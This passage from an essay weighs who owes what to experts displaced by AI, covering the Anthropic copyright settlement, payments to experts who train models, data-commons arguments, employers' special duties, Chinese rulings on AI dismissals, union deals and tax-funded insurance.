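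The list leaves out many books that Anthropic took. To qualify, a book had to come from one of two named pirate libraries, carry a standard book number and have a timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that the registration rule shut out many authors. In return for payment, rights holders gave up their claims over past copying and training. They kept claims about what Claude produces and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025, so the company has not bought a licence for future models.

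By April 2026 rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the works. The lawyers requested $187.5 million in fees, which Martínez-Olguín cut to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware reproduces a calculation by the author Courtney Milan that $3,127 remains for each claimed work after fees, expenses and a reserve for administration.

Anthropic is paying the Bartz settlement in instalments. *Next Steps in Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (TAA, 2026) quotes the authors' lawyers as allotting $2,203.56 per work from the money received so far, with another $450 million due by September 2027. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November 2026, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that authors began to receive them that week. Payment is delayed for works whose owners disagree about the split. Two appeals by outside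 law firms challenge only the attorneys' fees, according to *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026). A class member also filed a notice of appeal in late August, objecting among other things to the exclusion of unregistered books.

Alsup's reasoning on training does not bind other judges, and his colleague Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with it two days later in the suit against Meta. Chhabria wrote that copying protected works to train AI without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. He feared that models would flood the market with cheap substitutes for the books they were trained on, such as romance novels or the lesser-known biographies of Lyndon B. Johnson, and so weaken people's incentive to write. He still ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors who sued had offered no evidence of such flooding.

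Chhabria rejected the authors' complaint that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Mass Law Blog calls this kind of complaint circular, since writers lose a fee only if they had a right to charge one. The blog suggests that new laws providing for collective or compulsory licensing might handle the matter better than judges can. About a hundred authors and publishers who left the Anthropic settlement have sued separately, and cases against Meta, Google and OpenAI were still running in July 2026, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reported.

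Even if Chhabria's view prevails, it will do little for displaced experts. A lawyer whose textbook is used to train a model can claim for lost sales of the book, but not for the clients she loses to the model.

### What the settlement is worth beside a salary

A document reviewer in the law firm earns $100,000 a year, or $400 for each of 250 working days. If she wrote one of the listed books and holds all the rights, her $3,127 equals about eight days' pay. If a publisher still holds rights under contract, the default split gives her half, $1,564, or about four days' pay.

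Suppose she then loses her job and finds another at $75,000. If she receives half the payment for each listed book, she would need 16 listed books to cover one year of lost pay. The settlement pays once, but the loss may recur every year until she retires.

Few people have written 16 books, but April Henry, who has written more than 30 mysteries and thrillers, has 22 titles on the list. She expects somewhere in the mid-$20,000s after her publishers and co-authors take their shares, according to The Next Web's *Authors say publishers want a cut of Anthropic’s payout, the NYT reports*. That is about a quarter of one year's pay for a reviewer. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and its half should come to about $21 million before costs.

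The comparison is slightly unfair, because the settlement was meant to compensate for illegal copies, not to replace anyone's income. For that purpose, $3,000 is generous for a book that Anthropic could have bought second-hand for a few dollars. But the largest recovery in the history of American copyright still amounts to a few days' wages per book, which should temper hopes that copyright will support displaced professionals.

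### Experts paid to teach the models

Developers also pay for expertise directly, either as employers or through recruiting companies such as Mercor. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than a hundred former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, as part of an effort to automate junior bankers' work. At that rate, 2,000 hours of work in a year would earn $300,000, though hourly contractors aren't guaranteed that many hours.

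These experts consented and were paid, so the complaints that authors make don't apply to them. They might still object that they sold something permanent for a temporary wage. Suppose a reviewer earns $20,000 for 200 hours of grading, and her colleagues at one firm alone lose $800,000 a year in pay to the resulting system. But an engineer who designs a machine also gets a salary and no share of what the machine earns, and few people think this wrongs him. If the reviewer knew what the work was for, it is hard to see why she should have a better claim than the engineer.

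Her colleagues have more to complain about, because they bear the loss and signed nothing. The reviewer herself has little choice, because if she refuses the contract, the developer will find another reviewer and she'll lose her job anyway, without the $20,000. Every reviewer faces the same choice, so they may all accept, even though they would all have done better if everyone had refused or held out for a royalty. The developer therefore pays only what one replaceable expert can demand, which may be far less than the whole profession's knowledge is worth to it.

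Reviewers could solve this by bargaining together, but American competition law generally forbids independent contractors to agree on prices, though employees may do so through a union. There is good reason for the rule, since a profession that could withhold its knowledge from machines could also keep its fees high, as medieval guilds did. Part of a royalty won by joint refusal would therefore pay for expertise, and the rest would be an extra charge on people who need lawyers.

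An employer may be able to get the same teaching without a separate contract. Suppose the law firm records its reviewers' screens and notes to train the system. The reviewers would then be doing two jobs for one wage, reviewing documents and training their replacement. The firm probably owns the recordings, as it does the marked-up files, but the reviewers agreed to their pay when their work could teach at most a few junior colleagues.

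The idea of data as labour is most convincing here, because the firm knows whose work it recorded and could have asked them. It can also work out a fair price from what outsiders would charge. At $100 an hour, 200 hours from each of ten reviewers would cost $200,000, or two-fifths of what the firm and its clients save in the first year.

### The data commons

Furendal thinks the most reasonable argument for sharing the gains treats data as common property rather than paying each person for their own. Models learn from recorded human culture as a whole, including the work of people long dead, and even the improved algorithms that made the data useful depended on earlier science. He argues that developers are enclosing a digital commons, as landlords once fenced off village land, and should share the benefits widely. He calls this enclosure a form of "primitive accumulation", Marx's term for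 the seizures of land and other property that gave early capitalists their start.

He draws on Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, who proposed a remedy for enclosure in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine held that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. Farmers made the land far more productive and were entitled to the value they added, but they could not improve it without occupying it, so they owed the community a ground-rent. He proposed to collect it by taxing inheritances. Everyone, rich or poor, would receive £15 at 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

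The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading advocate of a universal basic income, extends the idea from land to everything people inherit, including technology and the chance to hold a well-paid job. In a 2017 book, he and Yannick Vanderborght describe the taxes that would fund a basic income as fees that today's producers pay for the private use of what everyone inherited.

This version avoids most of the problems with paying individuals. Nobody has to prove which sentence improved which model, or find out who signed which agreement in 2008. Someone who has never written anything has as strong a claim as a bestselling novelist. Senator Sanders's plan for a public fund relies on the same idea.

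The obvious objection is that copying knowledge does not use it up, as Locke's example of the river suggests. In Furendal's version, a company that builds a hydroelectric plant on the river owns the electricity, and the water flows on to whoever wants to build the next plant.

He answers that the opportunity won't come again, because the leading companies have already used most of the great stock of good human writing that was on the internet around 2022. Training on machine-made text risks "model collapse", in which errors multiply from one model to the next. Meanwhile, AI may ruin the news sites and other businesses that paid people to write. Part of this reply is weaker now, since developers have kept improving their models while training them partly on text that other models generated. The worry about the future supply of human writing is more serious. If programmers' forums empty and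 newspapers close, later users will be worse off, even though nobody took any existing writing away from them.

The objection is a bigger problem for the comparison with Paine. Land earns rent because it is scarce, so a farmer with a good field has something his neighbours can't have. If every developer can train on the same texts, the texts alone give none of them an advantage, and competition should pass the gains on to customers. A developer can keep large gains only if it has something its rivals lack, such as chips, capital, secret methods or an exclusive deal for data. Paine's reasoning would justify charging a developer for an exclusive deal. It would also justify charging Stack Overflow, which sold access to an archive its users had written for everyone. It gives little reason to charge a developer for training on texts that are open to everyone.

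Van Parijs's version avoids this problem because it doesn't require that anybody lost anything. On his view, people who profit from an inheritance owe something to the other heirs, even if the inheritance is as large as before. But this applies to nearly everyone with a good income. The reviewers' $100,000 salaries also rested on centuries of law that they did nothing to create. By this reasoning, they owed a fee while employed, and once displaced they have the same claim as a farmer or a surgeon.

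### Do human learners pay?

Developers' defenders also compare a model's training to human learning. Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) recounts that Alsup compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer" and thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they drew on something they had read. He likened complaints about competition from the models to complaints that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of rival books. Chhabria called this comparison "inapt", because one person with a model can produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

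AI developers differ from human learners in scale, but also in what they give back. A law graduate reads court opinions for free, but she pays tuition and learns confidentiality review from older colleagues who put up with her mistakes. Later she trains others, and some of what she writes becomes material for the next generation. A profession's knowledge survives because most people who take from it also add to it. A developer that keeps its model private and sells only access may add much less, although one that publishes its weights arguably gives back more than any graduate.

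People who learn from others' work give something back, mainly by helping to maintain the shared stock of knowledge. If AI developers should pay on the same terms, their money might go to forums, law reports, newspapers and the training of junior staff. A reviewer displaced by AI would receive some of it only if she took part in one of these.

### Payment or ownership

Both versions of the view support some payment, but neither is enough on its own to justify ownership. A sawmill can charge for the timber it supplies for a ship, but supplying timber doesn't entitle it to a share of the ship or a say in how it is sailed. Furendal himself accepts that the commons argument shows only that fair compensation is necessary, and that a basic income or a grant to every adult might be enough. A developer that took people's knowledge without asking owes a price and perhaps a penalty, as in Anthropic's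 case.

Shares could still be a sensible way to pay contributors. When a developer trains a model, nobody knows whether it will earn a million dollars or a hundred billion, so any fixed price will probably turn out badly wrong for one side. The value of a royalty or a block of shares adjusts with earnings. This argument is practical, and a large enough cash payment would satisfy the contributors' claim equally well.

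The public might hope for more as co-owners of the commons, since commoners usually decide on what terms outsiders may use their land. This is a reason for the public to set conditions on access to public records and archives, but a much weaker reason for it to own a company's model weights, which engineers made with expensive computing.

The collective payment would also be modest unless AI grows enormously. A 10 percent fee on Meta's forecast revenue would come to between $14 and $41 a year for each of about 340 million Americans. Other developers would pay too, so the total might reach hundreds of dollars per person. But the texts came from all over the world, and if everyone alive has an equal claim, Meta's fee would provide less than $2 a year each.

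Displaced experts do poorly under every version of this view. Suppose two translators lose the same work to the same system, but one had spent years posting her translations online while the other had delivered hers privately to clients. If developers pay individual contributors, the first translator gets a little and the second gets nothing. If developers pay into a common fund, both get what everyone else gets. Neither payment depends on how much the translators lost, so if anyone owes them for that loss, it must be because they were displaced.

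## The view that firms which displace experts owe them something

Many people think that a firm that replaces its staff with an AI system owes them something for the loss itself, regardless of what they wrote or where the training data came from. Philosophers call this a special duty, which particular people have because of what they did or their relationship to someone, unlike a general duty, such as the duty not to defraud, which everybody has. Defenders of the owners' claim reply that competition harms people every day without wronging them. So anyone who believes in a special duty has to explain why the law firm owes its own eight reviewers something that it doesn't owe a rival's staff, who may also lose their jobs if the firm undercuts their employer.

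### Cause, dependence and expectations

When the partners signed the licence, they knew it would take a $100,000 salary from each of eight people, and they signed to avoid paying those salaries. Foreseeing a loss doesn't make it wrong to cause it, since competitors foresee each other's losses all the time. But people sometimes owe money for harm that they were right to cause. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock through a violent storm. This was sensible, because casting off might have wrecked the ship, but the waves threw it against the dock and did $500 of damage. The Supreme Court of Minnesota made the shipowner pay, because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. By the same reasoning, the partners may be right to license the system and still owe the reviewers part of the $500,000 it saves.

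But a reviewer doesn't own her job the way the dock's owner owned the dock. She sold the firm her work month by month, and the firm stopped buying it. If that were enough to create a debt, every client who changed lawyers would owe their old lawyer something. So if the firm owes her something, it must be because of something else about their relationship.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers a possible basis for this duty in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argues that parents, friends and professionals have special responsibilities because certain people are especially vulnerable to their choices, whether or not they promised anything. The more our choices can affect someone's interests, the more responsibility we have to protect them. The reviewers are vulnerable to the partners in this way. The partners choose the date, know about it months before anyone else, and decide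 whether to look for other work the reviewers could do. A reviewer who has spent fifteen years learning the habits of the firm's clients may know a great deal that no other employer will pay for. The rival's staff may suffer just as much, but the partners don't know who they are and can do little to help them.

Dependence explains why the firm might owe more to a 58-year-old reviewer than to a 30-year-old with two job offers, even if they earn the same. But it supports only a limited duty. A tenant depends on her landlord, and most people conclude that he owes her fair warning rather than a home for life. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Ethical Implications of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Business and Society*, ask whether firms have a natural duty to offer employment. Dependence gives little support for one, because people don't depend in this way on a firm that has never hired them.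 And if the government supports people well between jobs, the reviewers depend less on the firm, so by Goodin's reasoning it has less responsibility for them.

Experts have a further complaint, because they paid for their skills before they could sell them. An American lawyer typically spends seven years at university, often in debt, expecting to find work afterwards. That expectation alone doesn't give her a right to work, but it does give her a moral claim against those who encouraged it. For most of her training, those were universities and the profession, long before the firm hired her.

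A firm is responsible for the investments it encouraged its workers to make. Suppose it told a reviewer that specialists had a future there, and so persuaded her to spend two years learning about pharmaceutical patents for $80,000 a year when she could have earned $100,000 elsewhere. If it replaces her soon afterwards, she has lost the $40,000 she invested at its suggestion. Her claim to that money is much stronger than any claim to her future salary, and it would hold even if she found a better job the next day.

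### Dividing the duty between the law firm and the developer

Suppose the eight find work at $75,000 and together lose $200,000 a year. If that loss were divided in proportion to the firm's $500,000 and the developer's $100,000, the firm would pay about $167,000 and the developer about $33,000, or 11 percent of the licence fee.

These sums are less certain than they look. The developer's $100,000 isn't all profit. If clients bargain $400,000 of the saving out of the firm, the firm keeps only as much as the developer receives, and most of the gain goes to the clients. The clients never employed the reviewers or decided to dismiss them, and the reviewers didn't depend on the clients. The firm could make clients contribute only through their bills.

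If the duty depends on how much the reviewers rely on each party, nearly all of it falls on the firm. The developer doesn't know the reviewers' names and couldn't warn them directly. But Goodin's argument extends to groups. When people are vulnerable to what several parties do together, those parties ought to organise themselves to protect them, and a handful of developers could do so more easily than thousands of law firms. A developer also learns before its customers which tasks its next model will handle, so it can give an earlier warning than any employer could.

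Sometimes one firm gains from replacing experts and another has to dismiss them. If a company uses AI instead of sending its contracts to a law firm, it saves the fees, while the law firm loses a customer and has to dismiss lawyers. A duty on employers would make the law firm pay severance just after losing the income, and the company that saved money would owe nothing.

For that reason it seems better to split the duty by type. Only the employer can give notice, consult people and look for other posts, so those duties should fall on it alone. The money could come from a levy on AI licences, which the company in the last example would pay like any other deployer. But a developer will raise its price to cover the levy if customers have nowhere cheaper to go. And if the law firm runs a free open model on rented computers, there is no licence to charge. The firm then saves $600,000, so it can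 reasonably bear the whole cost.

### What the firm would have to do

Stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman set out in *Strategic Management* (1984), is the best-known rival to Friedman's view of managers. It holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, including employees, customers, suppliers, neighbours and shareholders. Under this theory, the partners must consider the reviewers' interests, but there is no minimum that the reviewers must get, so the partners could decide that lower fees for clients matter more and dismiss all eight.

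Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf of Carnegie Mellon University think that neither traditional stakeholder theory nor the pursuit of shareholder wealth is adequate if machines replace workers on a large scale. They worry about meaning as well as money, according to Falk (2020), in *Meaning of Life and Purpose of Business Analyzed in Study*. Kim's father went through a crisis when he retired, even though he had enough to live on. They want companies to cultivate communities, modelled on the ancient Greek agora, whose members deliberate on how the business can serve the common good. Most dismissed reviewers would rather have a job. But the concern about meaning matters, and Spencer (2022), in *Automation and Well-Being*, shares it, arguing that work gives people skills, purpose and company. Research on unemployment also finds harm to well-being beyond the lost income. If so, a firm owes the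 people it displaces more than severance pay, and should first try to keep them in work.

A law firm that accepted this view would first consult its document reviewers before it signs the licence for the system, while it can still choose to take on more cases or replace fewer people. The reviewers also know which documents the system is likely to get wrong. The firm would then offer them other posts. Retraining is worth paying for if it leads to a job, but the partners can't honestly promise that a course in drafting contracts will lead to a lasting one.

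Notice is cheap by comparison, at about $133,000 for two months for eight people if the system starts on time and they stay on the payroll. Severance covers the gap before the next job. A share of the savings is the most far-reaching, because it continues as long as the firm benefits. If the firm paid out 20 percent, each reviewer would receive $12,500 a year, half the pay lost by someone who now earns $75,000.

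In *Ethics and automation*, Mayor recounts a case study by Susan Winterberg of Harvard on two rounds of job cuts at Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, one harsh and one generous. In 2008 Nokia closed a factory in Bochum, Germany, just after reporting a record profit. Workers arrived to find the gates locked and went to a nearby arena, where managers told them that their jobs were moving abroad. Protests and boycotts cost the company money and customers. When Nokia had to shrink its phone business in 2011, it warned people months ahead, offered them other posts, training or grants to start a different career, and even invited local competitors to its careers fairs. Winterberg found that staff engagement held up and research projects were still completed.

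Nokia's example is encouraging, but the company was responding to the iPhone rather than to automation, and it needed the people it was dismissing to finish their work. The law firm will hardly need its reviewers once the system runs, so self-interest gives it much less reason to be generous.

### What the law requires

American and European law on mass dismissals would do nothing for the eight reviewers, because there are too few of them. The American rules come from the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, and the European ones from a directive of 1998. In the simplest cases, they compare with Chinese law like this:

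| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | 50 or more job losses at one site, in a business with at least 100 staff | 10 dismissals within 30 days at a workplace with 21 to 99 staff | A single dismissal |
| What the employer must do | Give 60 days' notice | Consult workers' representatives, notify the authorities and wait 30 days | Try to agree on a changed contract, give 30 days' notice or a month's pay, and pay severance |
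| Does it cover the eight reviewers? | No | No | Yes |

The American act gives people time to look for another job but no say in the decision, and no federal law entitles them to severance. New Jersey is an exception among the states and requires a week's pay for each year of service in mass layoffs. European employers must discuss whether they can avoid or reduce the dismissals and how to help those affected. They must try to reach agreement but don't have to succeed. National laws often add to this. In Germany, for example, a works council (an elected body of employees) can negotiate a social plan that compensates the people dismissed.

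China has gone furthest in applying its ordinary dismissal law to AI. An employer there may end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides have failed to agree on new terms. Several firms have argued that replacing a job with AI is such a change, but tribunals have repeatedly rejected the argument. If a court finds a dismissal unlawful, the employer owes double the normal severance.

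The first widely noticed case concerned a man in Beijing who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in early 2024 and dismissed him late that year. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that an arbitration panel and two courts sided with him, reasoning that adopting AI is a business decision whose risks an employer should foresee and therefore may not shift onto the worker. This resembles the steamship case, except that nobody asked whether the man owned his job. It was enough that the company had chosen the change and expected to profit from it.

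The next case, in Hangzhou, involved a supervisor surnamed Zhou who checked the answers of AI models until the models took over the checking. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that his company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court held that a major change typically means something like a relocation or merger, and that an offer with such a pay cut was unreasonable. It also noted that the company wasn't shrinking or in difficulty, according to WYSU's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

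A company in Guangzhou abolished a graphic designer's post, saying AI could do the work, while creating a new post for a designer with broader duties. 赵 (2026), in *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, reports that the court ordered the company to pay him more than 35,000 yuan, about four months' wages, on top of the severance he had received. A judge explained that an employer must show that the job's function has disappeared permanently and that training or a transfer could not have saved the contract.

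These rulings don't forbid firms to replace people with AI. Employers can still reach an agreement with a worker, or use a separate legal provision that allows redundancies for major technological innovation. A lawyer quoted by 周 (2026), in *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？*, says that few firms have used this provision for AI because its standards are unclear, its procedures strict and its costs high. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor in Beijing, argues in the same article that AI replacement should nevertheless be handled under it. If other courts agree, Chinese employers will have a lawful way to make such cuts, and the debate will shift to how they must do it.

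### What unions have won

Dockers on the US West Coast bargained over mechanisation in the 1950s. Their union, led by Harry Bridges, had won rules that limited the load in each sling, set the size of work gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. Its leaders concluded that they could not hold off mechanisation indefinitely, so they gave up the rules in return for compensation while they still had bargaining power. The result was the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), a deal between the union and the employers' association.

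Employers gained the right to use labour-saving machines and no longer had to hire men they didn't need, though they could not speed up the individual docker's work. In return they paid $29 million into a fund, made up of $1.5 million already set aside and $5 million a year for five and a half years. The fund paid for early retirement and similar benefits, and guaranteed dockers a minimum weekly pay if new methods cut their hours, but not if trade declined. If the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion, so employers knew the most they would have to pay.

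*An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) describes the deal as the employers buying out the dockers' "property rights" in their old working rules. This is the strongest form of the argument from expectations, because employers had agreed to those rules and dockers had planned their lives around them. Document reviewers have no comparable rights that an employer could buy out.

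The agreement was a bargain for the employers. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a page on a local-history site, estimates that it saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, so the fund was roughly a seventh of the savings. At the same rate, the law firm would pay its eight former reviewers about $9,000 a year each, though the dockers also got higher wages and kept their jobs. In 1966 the union renewed the deal for $34.5 million over five years, with $13,000 for long-serving men who retired, but gave up the pay guarantee. The dockers won a new guarantee in 1972 after a 134-day strike, and financed it partly through a charge of one dollar a ton on containers packed or unpacked near the ports. That charge is a fair model for a levy on AI licences, since it used money raised from the new technology to support the people displaced by it. But the dockers won it because they could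 close the ports, whereas a law firm with a working AI system can carry on without its reviewers.

Hollywood's writers had some of the dockers' power in 2023, when their strike of several months halted much of the industry. Members then voted 99 percent in favor of a contract with guidelines on AI (Michigan Public, 2023). Studios must tell writers when material they give them came from AI, and can't force writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. AI text also doesn't count as literary material under the contract, so a studio can't generate a draft and pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite.

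The Writers Guild of America's new contract runs until May 2030, and the union's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* explains that the 2023 terms stay in force unless amended. Screen Daily reports that studios that license scripts to train a generative AI system must now notify the union in writing, and that the union may ask to discuss payment, though this falls well short of a right to a share. Screen actors approved a four-year contract in June 2026, with more than 90 percent in favour on a turnout of about 19 percent. The union's leaders say the contract protects members against synthetic performers, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

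The writers' clauses protect the terms on which people work with AI but, unlike the dockers' fund, pay nothing to a writer whom no studio hires again.

### OpenAI's efficiency dividends

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that when routine work and operating costs fall, employers turn the savings into a "durable improvement in workers' benefits", according to its policy paper, quoted in Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. Employers would put more into pensions, healthcare and childcare, and would test a 32-hour or four-day week at full pay, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. The paper also favours a formal role for employees in deciding how their workplace uses AI, and incentives for companies that keep and retrain staff. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* adds that the trials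 would hold output constant, and that workers could receive some of the gains as bonuses tied to productivity.

At the law firm this would help the wrong people. After the system arrives, the remaining review takes 80 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. A 32-hour week would turn those into two and a half jobs, saving half a job out of the eight. The bigger pensions would go to whoever stays. A dividend works much better where AI makes everyone somewhat faster than where it does most of the job.

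The proposal would also have employers, who are OpenAI's customers, provide the dividend, although the same paper supports higher taxes on companies with lasting AI profits. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics see them as cover for avoiding regulation. The proposal does not require employers to do anything.

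### Did AI cause the dismissal?

Suppose the law firm lost a large client in the same month that it licensed the system. It might have dismissed three reviewers anyway, and nobody outside the firm could tell which three. Managers also have reasons to blame AI for ordinary cuts, because modernising sounds better than losing business. If a special duty applied only to displacement by AI, firms would instead insist that AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

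A court in Yantai ruled against a company that had dismissed a cashier with nine years' service, citing its new finance software. The news site 水母网 (2026) reports in *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工 法院：用人单位构成违法解除劳动合同* that the company's documents showed how it had reached the decision but didn't prove that the technology had made the dismissal necessary. Colleagues in the finance department still had their jobs, and the company had refused to pursue a transfer. The court awarded the cashier another 78,000 yuan. Putting the burden of proof on the employer works well when the employer cites AI, but a rule that required displaced workers to prove AI was the cause would work badly, since the firm holds all the records.

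What a firm owes the experts it displaces should not depend on whether AI replaced them. A reviewer depends on the firm just as much if it sends her work to a cheaper country, and an expectation that the firm encouraged matters just as much whatever ends it. Firms should therefore give notice, consultation and severance in every dismissal that isn't the worker's fault, and a share of the savings from every cut that makes them money. AI would then be special only in how many people it may affect at once. This would disappoint anyone who thinks AI displacement is a distinct injustice, but it would protect the eight reviewers better.

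### Would firms hire fewer people?

Making dismissal more expensive also makes hiring riskier. The basic Chinese formula is a month's pay for every year of service. If the firm owed that to the eight reviewers and each had worked there for ten years, the bill would come to about $667,000, or sixteen months of savings, though Chinese law caps the payment for high earners. A firm that foresees this may use contractors or wait for people to retire.

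The economist Edward Lazear used data from 22 developed countries in *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990) to estimate that requiring three months' severance pay for people with ten years' service would reduce the share of the population in work by about 1 percent. Economists who later corrected his data got different results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is probably larger for ten months' pay than for three.

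Some deterrence would be good, however. If the eight reviewers find no other work, replacing them makes the economy worse off, even though the firm gains. A firm that had to cover their $800,000 loss would keep them. If they could all find jobs at $75,000, the firm would pay them $200,000 a year and still come out $300,000 ahead.

If the only jobs available paid $30,000, the eight experts would lose $560,000 a year, more than the firm saves but less than the $600,000 that the firm and developer gain together. The change would still be worth making, but only if the developer cut its price or paid part of the compensation.

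Full cover pays a displaced reviewer the whole difference between the old salary and the new one, which leaves little reason to prefer a job at $75,000 to one at $30,000. A fixed payment avoids this problem but gives some people too much and others too little. Notice and consultation deter hiring least, and the case for them is strong even if the effect of severance is as large as Lazear thought.

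### People who were never on the payroll

A freelance translator who gets 90% of her income from one agency may depend on it more than any reviewer depends on the law firm. By Goodin's reasoning the agency owes her warning and help, but dismissal law generally doesn't cover her because she has no employment contract. Agencies could fix this by giving long-standing freelancers the same notice as staff. Another way is a union agreement like the one in Hollywood, where writers move from project to project and the union's terms cover whoever gets the next one. Most translators have no such union, and competition law is again an obstacle.

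Newcomers are much harder to help. The dockers' fund covered only men who were fully registered when the union signed, so a young man who might have joined them in 1963 got nothing. The same would happen at a law firm that stopped recruiting and let its reviewers retire. The graduate who would have had one of those jobs never depended on the firm or received any encouragement from it. Her law school did encourage her, and it may owe her an honest account of her prospects before it takes her tuition. But the savings are with the firms that didn't hire her, and nobody can say which of them would have done so.

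## The view that society as a whole should compensate the displaced

The law graduate whom nobody hired can make a claim on the society whose rules let firms replace people and keep the savings, even though no particular employer owes her anything. On this view, everyone who benefits from a flexible economy should pay taxes to insure those who might lose from it. The eight reviewers then don't have to prove that AI caused their dismissal, and the law firm may license the system as long as it pays its taxes.

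### Fair rules, and firms that follow them

The theory behind this comes from John Rawls, who argues in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that justice applies first to the basic structure of society, meaning how its major institutions fit together, assign rights and duties, and divide the benefits of cooperation. Tax law, property law and public education belong to this structure, but one law firm's staffing doesn't. The partners must obey the law and keep their contracts, but they needn't work out whether an AI system will make the country more equal. They could hardly do so, since the answer depends on where the reviewers find work and on what thousands of other firms do. Legislators can correct the overall result, which leaves people free to run their own firms and lives.

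Labour law offers a practical reason to divide responsibility in the same way. Estlund's *What Should We Do After Work?* lists the legal costs of employing people as one of the forces driving automation, so a duty that makes staff more expensive may hasten their replacement. OnLabor's *After Work* separates duties that only an employer can carry out from costs that have little to do with the job, such as health insurance. By that reasoning, the law firm should still give notice and consult its staff, but taxes should fund support that lasts for years.

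A firm can rely on this division only if the institutions are just. Rawls thought that people also have a duty to help create just institutions where they are missing. A law firm can't leave the reviewers to the state and then campaign against the tax that would support them. Rawls gives firms little guidance beyond this. According to *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance*, economic questions of this kind take up only about 5 percent of the two books that deal with them most directly.

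Rawls's theory may also give experts less support than they expect. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, and a reviewer who now earns $75,000 is not among the least advantaged. If AI made legal help affordable for poor clients, the principle might even favour replacing her.

### The insurance people would have bought

Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, finds another problem with the difference principle. If a government can afford either retraining or higher benefits, it must choose between giving people positions and giving them income, and Rawls did not say how to weigh the two. Parr prefers an idea from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked what insurance people would have bought if they had not known their own risk. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023)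 describes how a government would apply this idea. It would work out the average policy people would have bought, charge everyone the premium through the tax system, and pay the benefit to everyone who suffers the misfortune.

For the imagined market to be fair, everyone must have the same amount to spend, insurers must offer everyone the same policies on the same terms, people must know the average risk but not their own, and both sides must know what each policy costs and achieves.

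Suppose 1,000 workers each earn $60,000 and know that machines will put 50 of them out of work for a year. Replacing half the lost pay would cost $1.5 million, or $1,500 for each of the 1,000 workers, and replacing all of it would cost $3,000 each. A $10,000 retraining course for each displaced worker would add $500. Suppose also that 300 of the workers would buy nothing, 600 would buy half cover and the course, and 100 would buy full cover and the course. The median worker wants half cover and the course, so the state taxes each worker $2,000 and gives each displaced worker $30,000 and a course.

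Parr expects most people to want new opportunities for work as well as money, because a job also gives them skills, colleagues and recognition, so he expects them to choose retraining and policies that create jobs. He thinks a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, would probably be popular too. Unless machines were replacing people far faster than in 2022, he thinks few would choose a tax that slows automation, because they would lose the benefits of cheaper production and more pleasant work.

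Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, use economics to reach a similar conclusion. If people could insure themselves before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners from a new technology would compensate the losers as ordinary risk-sharing. Compensation through taxes imitates this insurance, which no market can provide. Workers would have had to buy it before anyone had conceived of AI, because the premium rises as soon as the danger is plausible. Innovators are the natural sellers, but they know more about the risk than the buyers do and would lose much of their reason to innovate if they insured everyone fully.

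A libertarian will reply that nobody signed this contract, and that the 300 who would have bought nothing are paying for a policy they didn't want. But Dworkin's method is a way to estimate a fair distribution of risk, and it doesn't rest on consent. Any tax system that treats people in groups will also charge some of them for things they would have refused. The harder problem is that nobody knows what people would have chosen, so a government can easily attribute its own preferences to them.

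Parr assumed that automation would mainly hurt people with low or medium skills. AI also threatens people who did well at school, but that doesn't defeat his argument, because a student who chose translation over plumbing in 2010 could not have known which was safer.

### Does displacement by AI deserve more?

Behind Parr's veil, people insure against losing their work, whatever the cause. He says he doesn't regard technological unemployment as morally distinctive. A translator whose agency closes in a recession may lose just as much as one whose agency buys an AI system.

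One argument for treating AI differently is that it produces gains that could fund compensation, while a recession doesn't. But this only shows where the money might come from. Korinek and Stiglitz make a political argument that if redistribution is too costly, the losers will rationally oppose progress, so society may want to buy their support. The same argument would have applied to coal miners and factory workers. The best argument is that AI may permanently destroy the value of a skill, so the usual few months of benefits are too short. But that is a reason to give more to anyone whose skill has lost its market, including people displaced by trade.

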